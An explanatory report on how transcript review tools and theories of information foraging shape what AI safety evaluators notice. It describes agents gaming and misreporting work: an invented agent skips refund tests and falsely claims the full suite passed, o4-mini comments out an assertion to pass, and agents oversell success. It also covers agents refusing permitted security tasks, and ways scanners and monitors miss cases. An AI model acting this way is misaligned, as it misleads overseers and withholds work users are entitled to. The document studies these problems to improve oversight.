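# How transcript review interfaces affect what AI safety evaluators notice and report

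## What transcript review is and where the interface enters

Transcript review means reading the records of AI test runs to find out what a model did, beyond whether it got the right answer. The models work as agents, which means they run in a loop, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, until they finish a task or exhaust their budget. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a transcript is the full record of a run. Government institutes, AI companies and independent research groups review transcripts when they assess whether a model is capable, honest and safe. Most reviewers use software with a search box, summaries and automatic flags, and seldom read a transcript as a plain file from top to bottom. These features largely determine which passages they see.

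### What a transcript contains

A transcript usually contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A system message describes the agent's role, and a user message gives the task. The agent then writes a message that can hold reasoning, commentary and a tool call, the tool's output follows as the next message, and the loop repeats. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) also include metadata such as timestamps, error codes and scores. They call all such records "logs", a term many evaluators use interchangeably with "transcripts".

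Take an invented run of 212 messages. A developer asks an agent to fix a date bug in a billing program, to run the full test suite afterwards and to leave the tests themselves alone. By message 140 the agent has found the bug and changed two lines. Its reasoning in message 141 reads: "The refund tests need the payment server and keep timing out. I'll skip them for now." The tool call in that message, and the output in the next, are these:

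```
pytest tests/ --ignore=tests/test_refunds.py
48 passed in 6.21s
```

The run ends seventy messages later with the agent's self-report on what it did: "Date bug fixed. Full test suite passes." A grading script checks the date function and records a pass.

Each of these pieces is ordinary. Programmers often skip slow tests, and the 48 tests did pass. A reader can spot the false statement only by comparing the command in message 141 with the instruction at the top and the last line.

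### What a score leaves out

Evaluators mostly publish pass rates, the share of tasks an agent solves. A pass rate doesn't distinguish between failures with different causes. UK AISI had nine models attempt 71 security puzzles ten times each, and noticed that about 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the agent's messages were variants of an apology and a refusal, typically entered through the tool meant for submitting answers. The scoring treated these refusals as failed attempts, so the model's pass rate could not support any claim about the tasks it had declined.

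Faulty tasks distort scores in the same direction. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent plays a customer service worker. They used the scores to decide where to read, starting with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a serious flaw in an agent's scaffold, the code wrapped around the model, that was found only after the evaluations were complete.

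Shortcuts raise a model's test scores. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its test records and found a run in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail. (An assertion is a line of code that halts the program when some condition does not hold.) The model turned the assertion into a comment so that it no longer ran, and its submission passed the tests.

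Agents can also misreport their work, in successful runs as well as failed ones. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study from the research lab Transluce, found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of real coding sessions by open-source developers. Some conduct doesn't affect the outcome at all. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considers it.

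Kirgis and colleagues accept that a well-built test would, in theory, make reading transcripts unnecessary, but they argue that even careful evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut. The airline case only partly supports them, since a good proofreader might have caught the contradictions in the tasks without opening a transcript. The refund tests support them better, because the bug really was fixed and the fix would still have passed a stricter check of the date function.

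### How much there is to read

Most of the 6,390 transcripts in the UK AISI study had between 100 and 800 messages, and many were longer than 10,000 words. At 10,000 words each, the full set would be about 64 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need over 4,200 hours to read it, or roughly two working years.

Newer tests are far larger. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluation runs can take 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task (a token is a word or a piece of one) and calls reliance on manual review infeasible at that size. In the largest search described so far, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the real internet (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). That first pass flagged 9.2 million,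 about 2%, and the company's own model, Claude, reviewed those, so people read almost none of the transcripts.

Evaluators cope by sampling, searching and scanning. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full and, to cover more of them, only the start and end of others. They also suggest looking at the few turns around a moment of interest. These two shortcuts are sensible, but both would probably miss the refund tests. The start and end of that run contain the instruction and the claim, which agree with each other, while the turns around message 141 contain the command but not the instruction or the claim it contradicts.

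### Subtle misalignment

That run is a case of subtle misalignment, which here means conduct that goes against the developer's or user's intent but looks like ordinary work unless someone reads the relevant passages closely or compares them. A common example is an agent reporting that a test passed when it never ran the test. Another is an agent that times a program six times and reports the fastest result as its typical speed. The reported number is real and all six timings are in the transcript, but a reader has to compare six tool outputs to see the problem.

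The definition covers conduct and makes no claim about motive, since the agent may have lost track of the skipped tests over seventy messages. It also excludes obvious misbehaviour. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions and counted misalignment only where the developer pushed back. That is a reasonable way to count departures that users notice, but it cannot count the ones nobody notices, where the design of a review tool should matter most.

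### What the interface puts in front of the reader

A display is the form in which a tool shows a transcript. Even a raw log is a display, since it shows every message in order and marks none as more important. Review tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout offer other displays. The table lists the relevant features and what each might show of the billing run.

| Feature | What it puts in front of the reader | The billing run, as it might appear |
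|---|---|---|
| Search | Passages that match a word or a question | No hit for "failed"; message 141 for "skip" |
| Ranking | The transcripts or passages that score highest on some measure, in order | Far down a list sorted by number of errors |
| Summaries | A short account in place of the record | "Fixed the date bug and ran the tests, which passed" |
| Labels and flags | A category, or a mark that calls attention to a transcript or passage | "Success", or a flag on message 141 |
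| Timelines | The events of the run laid out in sequence | An edit, then a test run, then a final report |
| Comparison views | Two or more runs side by side | 48 tests in this run, 61 in another attempt |
| Folded sections | A heading, with the text hidden until the reader clicks | "Ran pytest", with the rest of the command out of sight |

The amount of detail behind each entry varies by tool. CAISI's tool gives each flag a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a reader can go straight to the evidence. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* documentation for Inspect Scout describes a timeline as a tree in which each branch covers the work of one agent, tool or scorer.

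Each of these features can help or hinder a reader reviewing the billing run. A summary could mention the skipped tests. A search for "skip" finds them at once, but a reader would think to search for that word only if they already had some suspicion.

### Four steps from a bad run to a reported one

Misconduct in a transcript can fail to reach an evaluator's report at any of four steps. The tool (or a random draw) first has to surface it, meaning that it shows the reader the passage or a pointer to it. The reader then has to open the passage, recognise what is wrong with it, and decide to report it.

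Dubois and colleagues give an example of failure at the first. They searched for refusals using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few. Reading by hand then turned up clear refusals that used none of those terms.

Whether a reader opens a flagged transcript depends partly on how many false alarms they have already seen. Mohl and colleagues tested scanners, which are automatic checks that search transcripts for a pattern. On CVE-Bench, a security test in which hunting for hidden information is part of the task, the scanners flagged almost every transcript as possibly giving the agent improper access to answers. A reader who had already opened thirty such flags might understandably skip the next one.

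Reviewers can have the relevant passage in full view and still fail to recognize what it shows. In one CVE-Bench run, the agent used a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data, and neither the two scanners nor the human grader could determine whether that broke the rules. Automation bias, the tendency to let an automatic aid's output replace one's own checking, can also cause failures at this step.

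What an evaluator reports depends on what they think is worth writing down. One definition UK AISI offers of an "issue" in a transcript is a property that affects the capability claims an evaluator can make. By that definition, the billing run has no issue because the agent fixed the bug, but an evaluator concerned with honesty would still want the run in the report.

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain subtle misalignment. Let the chance of surfacing a bad one be 0.6, of opening it once surfaced 0.7, of recognising the problem once opened 0.65, and of reporting it once recognised 0.9. Then the expected number reported is

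20 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.9 ≈ 4.9

The tool surfaces 12 bad transcripts, the reader opens about 8 and recognises between 5 and 6, and about 5 reach the report. The probabilities are illustrative, not taken from a study. Each is conditional on the step before, so 0.65 is the chance that a reader recognises a bad transcript after opening it, and it may not hold for those left unopened.

This matters when somebody improves a single step. Raising the first probability to 0.9 would increase the expected total to 7.4 if nothing else changed. But a scanner that finds more real cases usually raises more false alarms too. If the longer queue cuts the chance that a reviewer opens a case from 0.7 to 0.5, the total is 5.3, hardly better than before. The extra cases may also be harder to recognise.

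Three standard measures describe such a review. Prevalence is the share of transcripts that contain the behaviour, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Recall is the share of all real cases that a search or review finds. The surfacing step found 12 of the 20, a recall of 60%, and recall for the review as a whole was about 25%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. If the tool flagged 300 transcripts to surface those 12, its precision is 4%. If the evaluators report six cases and one is a mistake, the precision of their report is 83%, even though it misses three quarters of the real cases.

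When bad transcripts are rare, reading at random is a poor substitute for a good tool. A reader who picks 200 of the 10,000 transcripts at random has about a two-in-three chance of drawing no bad ones.

It also makes recall hard to measure, because someone has to know how many real cases exist. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, had no ground truth (correct labels established independently) for checking its automatic monitors, so it built a set of manually reviewed transcripts. Mohl and colleagues say a usable estimate of recall needs about 100 confirmed cases. That means screening around 1,000 transcripts by hand at a prevalence of 10%, or 50,000 at the 0.2% in the invented example. They add that their own graders may have missed violations. If the scanner and the graders both miss a case, it isn't counted as real, so the measured recall comes out too high.

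## Theory: how people search and make sense of large collections

A reviewer with thousands of transcripts must repeatedly decide which one to open next and when to stop reading it. In the 1990s, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center studied the same decisions among people searching document collections and developed two theories. Information foraging theory describes how people divide their time among sources, and sensemaking theory describes how they build an account from what they find. Both lead to predictions about review tools that experiments could test.

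### Foraging for information

In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, Pirolli and Card (1995) adapted models that biologists use to predict what an animal will eat and how long it will stay in one spot. Biologists assume that evolution favours animals that take in the most energy for the time they spend. Pirolli and Card replaced energy with useful information.

A patch is a place where valuable items lie close together, such as a berry bush or a website. For a reviewer, each transcript can count as a patch. The choice of scale is open, as Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, points out, so one could also treat a whole test suite as the patch, or a stretch of twenty messages. The reader spends a total time T_B between patches, searching and scrolling through lists, and a total time T_W within them, reading. If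 G is the total value gained, the rate of gain is

R = G / (T_B + T_W)

A reviewer who spends 20 minutes looking for transcripts and 40 minutes reading them, and finds 12 clues, has a rate (R) of 0.2 clues a minute. The theory assumes that people behave roughly as if they were trying to maximize R. They can also raise R by changing their surroundings, which foraging theorists call enrichment. Saved links do this by cutting the time between patches, and a sharper search query does it by increasing the clues found per minute within a patch. Most features of a transcript review tool have one of these two effects.

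*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) combines this patch model with a diet model of which kinds of item a forager should pursue. Bryant retells Pirolli's example of a woman who runs a small business by email. Every message takes her a minute to read. Each order brings her $10 in profit, and one junk message in a hundred saves her $10, so reading junk earns her an average of 10 cents a minute. If she gets two orders in an eight-hour day, reading only orders earns her about 4 cents a minute, counting the wait, so she should read the junk too. If an order comes in every hour, reading only orders earns her about 16 cents a minute, so she should delete the junk unread. The amount of junk she receives doesn't affect either decision.

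If a scanner turns up plenty of blatant violations, a reviewer who wants the most confirmed cases per hour should skip the weak flags, however many there are. The skipped flags will often include subtle misalignment. Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993) draw a similar conclusion about faster access in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*. If good and bad periodicals both start arriving more often, an analyst should become pickier and leave more of the bad ones unread.

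### Information scent

Readers rarely know what a source is worth before they open it, so they guess from information scent, meaning cues such as a link's title or a snippet of text. Card, Pirolli and colleagues recorded eight sessions of people thinking aloud while searching the web, and found that scent strongly affected the path they took. Pirolli and Wai-Tat Fu later built a computer model that scored each link by how closely its words related to the user's goal. According to Bryant, the scores predicted which links people clicked and when they left a site, which they tended to do once the average scent of the remaining links fell below what they could expect elsewhere. Eight sessions are better evidence that scent matters than of how much it matters.

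Small errors in scent can make a search much longer. Bryant reproduces a hypothetical calculation by Pirolli of how many pages someone has to view to reach a target several links away. If the chance that a cue misleads the searcher is about 10% or less, the number of pages grows slowly with distance. Above that it grows steeply, because each wrong turn leads to pages where the searcher can take more wrong turns.

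A heading in a transcript viewer can be accurate and still have no useful scent. "Ran pytest" correctly describes message 141 of the billing run, but it gives someone looking for false claims no reason to click. Showing the option that excluded the refund tests would make the heading a much better cue and add perhaps thirty characters.

### When to stop reading a transcript

A forager usually gains more in its first minutes in a patch than in later ones. Under the marginal value theorem, it should leave when its rate of gain in the patch falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. *Optimal Foraging Theory* (Pyke, 2019) traces the underlying model to the biologist Eric Charnov in 1973.

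The rule follows from a line of calculus. Suppose all transcripts are alike, reading one for t minutes yields g(t) clues, and finding the next takes b minutes. The long-run rate is then g(t) / (b + t). It peaks where its derivative is zero, which happens when

g′(t) = g(t) / (b + t)

The left side is what the next minute of reading would add, and the right side is the average gain per minute. The reader does best by continuing until the two are equal and then moving on.

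If g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/10)), a transcript holds 10 clues, and a reader finds about 63% of them in the first ten minutes. The condition for the best stopping time becomes e^(t/10) = 1 + (b + t)/10, which has to be solved numerically. If finding the next transcript takes 20 minutes (b = 20), the best stopping time is about 15 minutes, when the reader has found 78% of the clues. If a better search tool cuts that search to 5 minutes, the best stopping time falls to about 8.6 minutes and the share found falls to 58%.

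This reader has good reason to read less, because doing so nearly doubles the number of clues found in a day. But reading less is a problem when the reader must combine several passages to notice that something is wrong. In the billing run, that takes three passages: the instruction, the test command and the closing claim. For the agent that timed a program six times and reported the fastest result, it takes six. Suppose the reader finds each passage independently, with the same chance as any other clue, and that, for simplicity, every transcript contains one such problem.

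| Over an eight-hour day | 20 minutes to find the next transcript | 5 minutes to find the next transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per transcript | 15.1 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Share of clues found in each | 78% | 58% |
| Transcripts read | 13.7 | 35.4 |
| Clues found | 107 | 204 |
| Three-passage problems found | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Six-passage problems found | 3.0 | 1.3 |

With faster search, the reader gets through more than twice as many transcripts but catches hardly any more three-passage problems and fewer than half as many six-passage problems. These figures are illustrative. They depend on the assumption that the reader notices each passage independently, which is doubtful because a reader who notices an odd command will probably look for the claim it contradicts.

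Fast search helps even with subtle problems, provided that readers don't also cut their reading to suit the obvious ones. A reader with the same 5-minute search who tried to find as many three-passage problems as possible, and ignored the count of clues, would spend about 22 minutes on each transcript and find 12.5 of these problems in a day. With the 20-minute search, the most a reader could find is 8.3.

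Ranking within a patch has a similar effect on reading time. Pirolli and Card analysed Scatter/Gather, a browser that sorted a collection of more than a million documents into clusters and listed the titles in each. Relevant and irrelevant titles were mixed at random, so users found relevant ones at a steady rate all the way down the list. Pirolli and Card calculated that if the system listed the titles most likely to be relevant first, users would find relevant titles quickly at the top and more slowly further down. Their overall rate would rise, and the best time to spend in each cluster would fall. Ranking therefore gives users a reason to stop early, but only if it measures what they are looking for.

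### How far the foraging model fits real readers

Transcript readers do not work out the optimal behaviour by solving for tangent lines. Pirolli and Card accepted that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough, but replied that this often amounts to optimising locally, with limited effort and imperfect information. On their view, the models describe which behaviour would work best in a given environment, and people may or may not arrive at it. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can attribute any departure from the optimum to a constraint that the model left out. The theory's predictions about direction, such as faster access leading to shorter visits, deserve more trust than a figure like 8.6 minutes.

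Experiments suggest that people use rules of thumb that respond to the same quantities. Bryant describes work by Payne, Duggan and Neth in which participants could switch between two tasks. They behaved as if they gave each task a set amount of time and extended it a little with every success. This fits a foraging rule proposed by Green, who compared it to a clockwork toy that runs down steadily but is wound a little by each success. A reviewer who works this way would probably abandon the billing run early, because nothing in its first 140 messages is suspicious enough to count as a success.

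Duggan and Payne found a related habit in people skimming text under time pressure, who read a section until the flow of information drops below some acceptable level, then jump to the next. Bryant notes that this works well only if the sections differ in value and the opening of each indicates how valuable the rest is. Agent transcripts often don't meet the second condition, because an agent can work properly for an hour and then cut a corner in one command. Skimming would still work for the transcripts that UK AISI found full of repeated refusals, which a reader could recognise within a few messages.

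Biologists have raised a different difficulty with the patch model, which assumes a completely informed forager that knows the gain curves and recognises each type of patch on sight (Stephens 1988, *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*). Eliassen (2009) asks how a real forager could know the average rate in its habitat, or even measure its own rate when food turns up at random. One answer is that it learns from experience, but learning suits someone who shops online every week better than a reviewer looking for a behaviour present in 0.2% of transcripts. After thirty transcripts without the behaviour, such a reviewer has learned almost nothing about the rate and may well conclude that careful reading isn't worthwhile.

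The most serious objection for safety work is that gain has no clear meaning when people don't know what they are looking for. Researchers could easily count gain in the Scatter/Gather studies because experts had already marked the documents relevant to each search task. Bryant, who wanted to apply the theory to military intelligence, regards defining value as perhaps the main obstacle, since analysts' goals are vague at the start and shift as they learn. Russell and colleagues similarly concede that part of the job is to establish the goals of the task.

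Bryant's reply is to use a proxy, just as biologists count calories because they can't observe an animal's reproductive fitness directly. A reviewer could count confirmed flags or suspicious passages. But a poor proxy can make a reviewer stop too early. In the worked example, a reader who counted clues stopped after 8.6 minutes, when the three-passage problems called for 22. Counting discoveries also treats time spent carefully reading a clean transcript as wasted foraging, even though clean transcripts are evidence for an evaluator who has to state how often a model misbehaves, and a large part of the evidence if the behaviour is rare.

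The model also assumes that a forager does one thing at a time. Russell and colleagues observed in 1993 that this assumption no longer holds when several agents share the work, especially if some are computers that need different amounts of time and resources for the same task. Current practice fits that description fairly well. A scanner can read every transcript while a person reads a few dozen, so the person now forages mostly among the scanner's outputs.

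### Making sense of what turns up

Finding a passage and understanding it are separate problems. Russell and colleagues define sensemaking as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer task-specific questions. They call the structure of the representation a schema. It works like a blank form, and the analyst looks for information to fill its slots. Rubrics and lists of misbehaviour categories are both schemas.

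Their main case is a Xerox team that set out in 1989 to design one training course covering 21 laser printers. The manuals for a single printer ran from 300 to 6,000 pages. The team began with schemas from its older courses, found that they didn't capture what the new course needed, and went through four versions. In the third, two people could reasonably describe the same part differently, one as a subsystem and the other as a component. The fourth removed that ambiguity. Three groups then spent five months filling in the forms, and a program grouped similar entries to find the concepts the printers shared.

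"Residue" drove these revisions. The term covers data that fit the schema badly or are missing, and slots that nobody uses. In this account, analysts fill in the schema and learn from the residue that they have been asking the wrong questions. They then split a category, merge two or add one.

Revising a schema takes more time the later it happens. Russell and colleagues divide the work of sensemaking into finding a schema, finding the data and entering the data in the schema. In the printer project, finding and entering data took over 75% of the total time. Each of the 21 databases held between 300 and 1,000 entries, so adding a new slot in the fourth month would have sent people back to manuals they had already read. Similarly, a reviewer who has labelled 300 transcripts may notice, in transcript 301, a kind of dishonesty that the labels don't cover. Adding the category properly means going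 through the first 300 again, while filing the case under the nearest existing label is much quicker.

*Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) combines foraging and sensemaking in one account of how intelligence analysts work, based partly on ten interviews. In the foraging loop, an analyst searches for sources, filters them, reads them, and extracts what seems to matter. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds a mental model and revises it until it fits the evidence. Analysts work in both directions, from data to a theory and from a theory to a search for more data.

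An analyst can miss or discount contrary evidence in either loop. An analyst with a theory searches for what bears on it, and so may filter out passages that would suggest a different theory. Passages that remain can still be discounted through confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who believes the billing agent is honest will see 48 passing tests as support for its closing claim, although the same line of output counts against the claim when read beside the command that produced it. People who discuss a case face to face also tend to dwell on the evidence they all share.

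Tools can reduce this bias somewhat. Pirolli's project centred on analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst draws up a grid of hypotheses against evidence and tries to disprove each hypothesis. In a study by Cheikes and colleagues that Pirolli cites, every participant showed confirmation bias, but those who used the method on paper distorted the evidence less, and non-experts benefited more. People who used a computer version considered no more evidence or hypotheses than those who used paper. When Pirolli's team tried a shared online version, groups with mixed starting views showed less bias than groups whose members leaned the same way, but did no better than people working alone. The gain seems to come mainly from having to write down a rival explanation, and the software seems to add little.

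### Predictions for review tools

The foraging model predicts that readers will spend less time on each transcript when the next one is easier to reach. To test this, an experimenter could give two groups the same transcripts and the same total time, but make one group wait before each new transcript opens. The group with instant access should open more transcripts, read less of each, and catch more of the obvious violations, but few or no more of those that require comparing messages far apart in a transcript. If both groups spent the same time reading each transcript, the model would be wrong about transcript review.

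Ranking transcripts should draw readers' attention to whatever the ranking measures. The billing run would be far down a list sorted by number of errors but near the top of one sorted by mismatches between commands and closing claims. Readers will probably also stop sooner on a ranked list than on a shuffled one, which experiments on result order in web search can help check. The worst case would be a list that readers trust although its order is unrelated to the problem. They would stop early even though the transcripts they had read were no more likely than the rest to show the problem.

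A summary works as scent when it helps a reader decide whether to open a transcript, and as a substitute when the reader goes no further. Either way, the chance that a reader opens the transcript should depend more on the summary's wording than on the transcript's contents. Few readers should open a transcript summarized as "Fixed the date bug and ran the tests, which passed", but many more should open it if the summary is "Fixed the date bug and ran the tests except those for refunds", even though the run is identical. Readers should therefore miss problems mostly in transcripts whose summaries left out the telling detail, and they may miss more in those transcripts than readers who had no summary. A test of this would need to vary only that detail in the summary.

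Preset categories spare reviewers the work of finding a schema. Russell and colleagues expected people to spend the saved time on other steps, such as covering more data. Reviewers with a ready-made list should therefore get through more transcripts per hour and, if the categories are clear, agree with each other more often. They should also be better at finding any problem the list describes well. With a category such as "claims about tests that don't match the commands", a reviewer knows exactly which passages to compare, which would probably help more with the billing run than an extra ten minutes of reading.

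Reviewers who work from a list of categories can be expected to report fewer of the problems it leaves out. An experimenter could test this by planting two equally visible misbehaviours, one that fits a category and one that fits none, and comparing readers who have the list with readers who start from a blank page. The theory implies that readers with the list will report the first more often and the second less often. As a remedy, it suggests letting readers mark a passage as "doesn't fit" in one click, without having to propose a new category or relabel old transcripts. Somebody can decide later whether the marked passages deserve a category of their own.

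## What current review tools show first

Evaluators use Docent, Inspect Scout and Transect to review transcripts. Together, the three tools have most of the features that foraging and sensemaking theories make predictions about. All three can show a reader the original messages, but they differ in how much model-written text the reader sees before reaching them.

| | Docent | Inspect Scout | Transect |
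|---|---|---|---|
| On opening | The steps of an analysis, each with its query or prompt and a table of results | Transcripts to filter and search, or the results of a scan | Details of the test's setup, then a timeline of one run |
| After a click | A single result, or the transcript behind it | The transcript | Excerpts from the transcript |
| Written by a model | The analysis steps, many of the results and the closing report | Labels and explanations, unless the scanner only matches text | Labels for each stretch of the run, with headlines and short summaries |
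| Link to the source | Citations to whatever text the step received | Numbers of the relevant messages | A link from each label or event to its place in the run |

### Docent

Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* describes an early success with Docent. The tool revealed that an agent had tried to use software packages missing from its test environment. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's solve rate on InterCode, a test often used to gauge cyber risk, from 68.6% to 78%.

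In the original design, a reader started a search by typing a description of the behaviour they wanted to find. A judge model then compared each selected run with this description, which served as a rubric. The judge's answers could cite passages, and Transluce's guide describes these citations as clickable links. Docent could then sort the results into clusters, so that someone looking into failed runs would see the most common faults in the test environment. For readers who are unsure what to look for, the guide recommends starting with a broad description, such as "cases of cheating", and refining it after seeing the first results.

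That guide now opens with a notice that Transluce no longer recommends search and clustering as a primary workflow. An earlier version of Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* sent new users straight to those two features. In the newer version, Transluce describes a platform that analyses runs and explains which failures drive a team's results.

Users now ask their question through a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, such as Claude Code. The agent writes a short script, which Docent displays as an analysis plan. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the plan combines query steps, which select and count records by fixed rules, with reading steps, which pass the selected records to a language model with a prompt. The agent can then write a report that cites the runs supporting each claim. Clustering remains available as one possible reading step.

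Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) supports displaying a plan because coding agents can speed up analysis but may parse data wrongly, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that support a misleading story. These mistakes don't show in the final output, and checking for them in hundreds of lines of the agent's logs is tedious. A plan reduces the method to a few steps that a person can inspect, which is an improvement on a report with no visible method. It is less clear whether a plan improves on the older search, because readers using that search wrote the question and looked through the matches themselves.

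In a worked example from Transluce's documentation, a query selects 100 transcripts, and a small model writes one or two sentences about the mistakes in each. A second query gathers the 100 summaries, and a larger model sorts them into five to ten categories without receiving the transcripts. If the billing run were among the 100, the categories could reflect its skipped refund tests only if the small model had mentioned them.

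The links have the same limit. Transluce cautions that a step can cite only the items passed directly to it, not the items those items cite. A claim about a category therefore links to a summary, and the reader can follow links from there to message 141 only if the summary has citations of its own.

On the plan's screen, each reading step shows a one-line description, the full prompt and a table with one row per result. Clicking a row opens the result in a sidebar. Tables from query steps can also link to transcripts if the coding agent included an identifying column. Readers can't sort or filter those tables, so to bring the most suspicious runs to the top, they have to ask the coding agent to rewrite the query.

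The plan also determines how much of each transcript the judge model receives. By default, the judge gets every message but no metadata, and a query can limit it to a slice, such as the last five messages. For the billing run, that slice would include the claim that the full suite passed, but not the instruction or the command that make it false. A reader could catch this by checking the query, if they considered what the last five messages leave out. In a demonstration on SWE-rebench, a software engineering test, Transluce found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes with a plan that selected up to 200 successful runs. Selecting successful runs makes sense when the concern is an inflated score, but that search would miss a false report in a failed run.

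Users can approve each reading step before it runs, but they don't have to. Transluce's *Analysis Quickstart* recommends the coding agent's auto-approval mode, and a separate setting in Docent lets plans run without confirmation. Two of Transluce's sample prompts end by telling the agent to accept the plan and generate a report. Users who follow them see the report first and can check the plan afterwards. The foraging model gives some reason to think few will, since checking takes time and a plausible report already seems to provide the findings.

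Transluce has used such plans to compare two OpenAI models on the Terminal-Bench test. It also warns that a model asked to compare two runs will probably produce a difference even when no valid one exists. It advises using such comparisons to propose hypotheses, and testing them with data collected on each run separately.

### Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout leaves more of the analysis to the evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has recognised a test, and calls to unavailable commands. Some scanners don't use a model. The one for unavailable commands, for example, matches a fixed pattern and returns the command with its message number, so the evaluator sees only the transcript's own words. Scanners that use a judge model add a label and an explanation.

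Dubois and colleagues take a refusal scanner through all seven of their steps. They had given agents the 40 security puzzles in a test called Cybench, and the results were unexpectedly poor. When they read low-scoring runs, they found agents that described key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. Their keyword search missed refusals in other words, so they turned to a judge model, which sorted each transcript into one of four categories:

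- no refusal, where the agent earnestly tries to solve the task
- partial refusal, where it objects but makes meaningful progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without openly refusing
- critical refusal, where it keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

The judge received whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. Its explanations cite message numbers, for example to show that an agent refused at message 3 and continued at message 7. In early trials on 10 to 20 transcripts, the judge sometimes continued the puzzle instead of grading the transcript, until Dubois and colleagues clarified the instructions.

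To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled a set of transcripts by hand and compared the two sets of labels. The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 reaches 1 only if the scanner finds every real case and raises no false alarms. The reported score was 0.998 for detecting whether a transcript contained a refusal, with 99.0% accuracy across the four labels. It isn't clear which model produced these figures, because Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner model they validated but credit the scores to Sonnet 4 in the next sentence. They also say the validation set was 25% of their dataset, which would be about 312 of the 1,247 transcripts they describe, but they report 400 samples.

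On that validation set of 400 transcripts, an F1 of 0.998 is possible only if the scanner made a single error and at least 200 of the transcripts contained refusals. Subtle misalignment is much rarer. If the one error was a false alarm, the false alarm rate was at least 0.5%. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts with 20 bad ones, that rate would produce about 50 false alarms, and at best 29% of the flags would be real. One error is too few to estimate a rate, but the arithmetic shows that a scanner with a near-perfect F1 on common behaviour can still produce mostly false alarms on rare behaviour.

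When Dubois and colleagues read the validation results, they found that some agents had given up, claiming that the task was unsolvable or that the test environment had problems. They next rewrote the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable, and they report that the new wording helped with borderline cases.

F1 alone would probably not have revealed this gap, because it measures agreement with human labels, and a person who applies the same narrow definition will leave out the same cases. The abandoned tasks were what Russell and colleagues call residue, and someone noticed them by continuing to read transcripts after the score came out almost perfect. A drawback of the wider definition is that an agent now seems to count as refusing if it stops because its task can't be solved and honestly reports this.

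### Transect

UK AISI introduced Transect in October 2026 to help reviewers with single runs that are too long to read. It builds on Inspect Scout. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn that model-assisted tools can end up replacing "unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". A judge model adds more text to interpret, may overstate its confidence, and makes errors that are hard to check. Transect therefore links each label to its source and shows how consistently the judge applied it.

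A Transect report opens with the setup of the test, followed by a timeline that counts the model's outputs from left to right. Several layers of the timeline come straight from the log, with no model involved:

- the number of tokens used at each point
- messages from human operators
- the launch of sub-agents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work
- context compactions, where software condenses the agent's earlier messages to free up space.

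Another layer contains a judge model's labels for each stretch of the run. The evaluator chooses the set of labels in advance for a whole family of tests, and Transect adds "none of the above" so that the judge doesn't have to pick a label that fits badly. Each stretch also has a card with a model-written headline and summary. The transcript excerpts on the card are collapsed until the reader expands them.

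The built-in judge receives only up to 300 characters of each message and of the agent's reasoning, along with the names of the tools but not the commands. In the billing run, the reasoning in message 141 is short enough to fit, so a summary could mention the skipped tests. If the log held no readable reasoning, the judge's input might show only that the agent had used its command line. Either way, the label for that stretch would probably be something like "testing", which gives a reviewer no more sign of the skipped tests than "Ran pytest" does.

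Two other defaults affect what a reader can notice. If the user doesn't choose which attempts to analyse, Transect takes the earliest successful one, so a model that refuses most of its tasks could look cooperative. It also labels sub-agents by what the main agent asked them to do. A sub-agent told to survey the literature keeps that label even if it spends the whole time debugging. An experimental mode that includes the sub-agent's recorded activity is off by default.

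The published case covers one attempt at an AI research project. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had to invent a way to detect when changes in incoming data make a certain kind of model less accurate, and write a paper about it. The run generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the main agent delegated to sub-agents. For the timeline, Pilditch and colleagues used a custom scanner that read the main agent's full messages and commands and gave each of that agent's 580 outputs one label.

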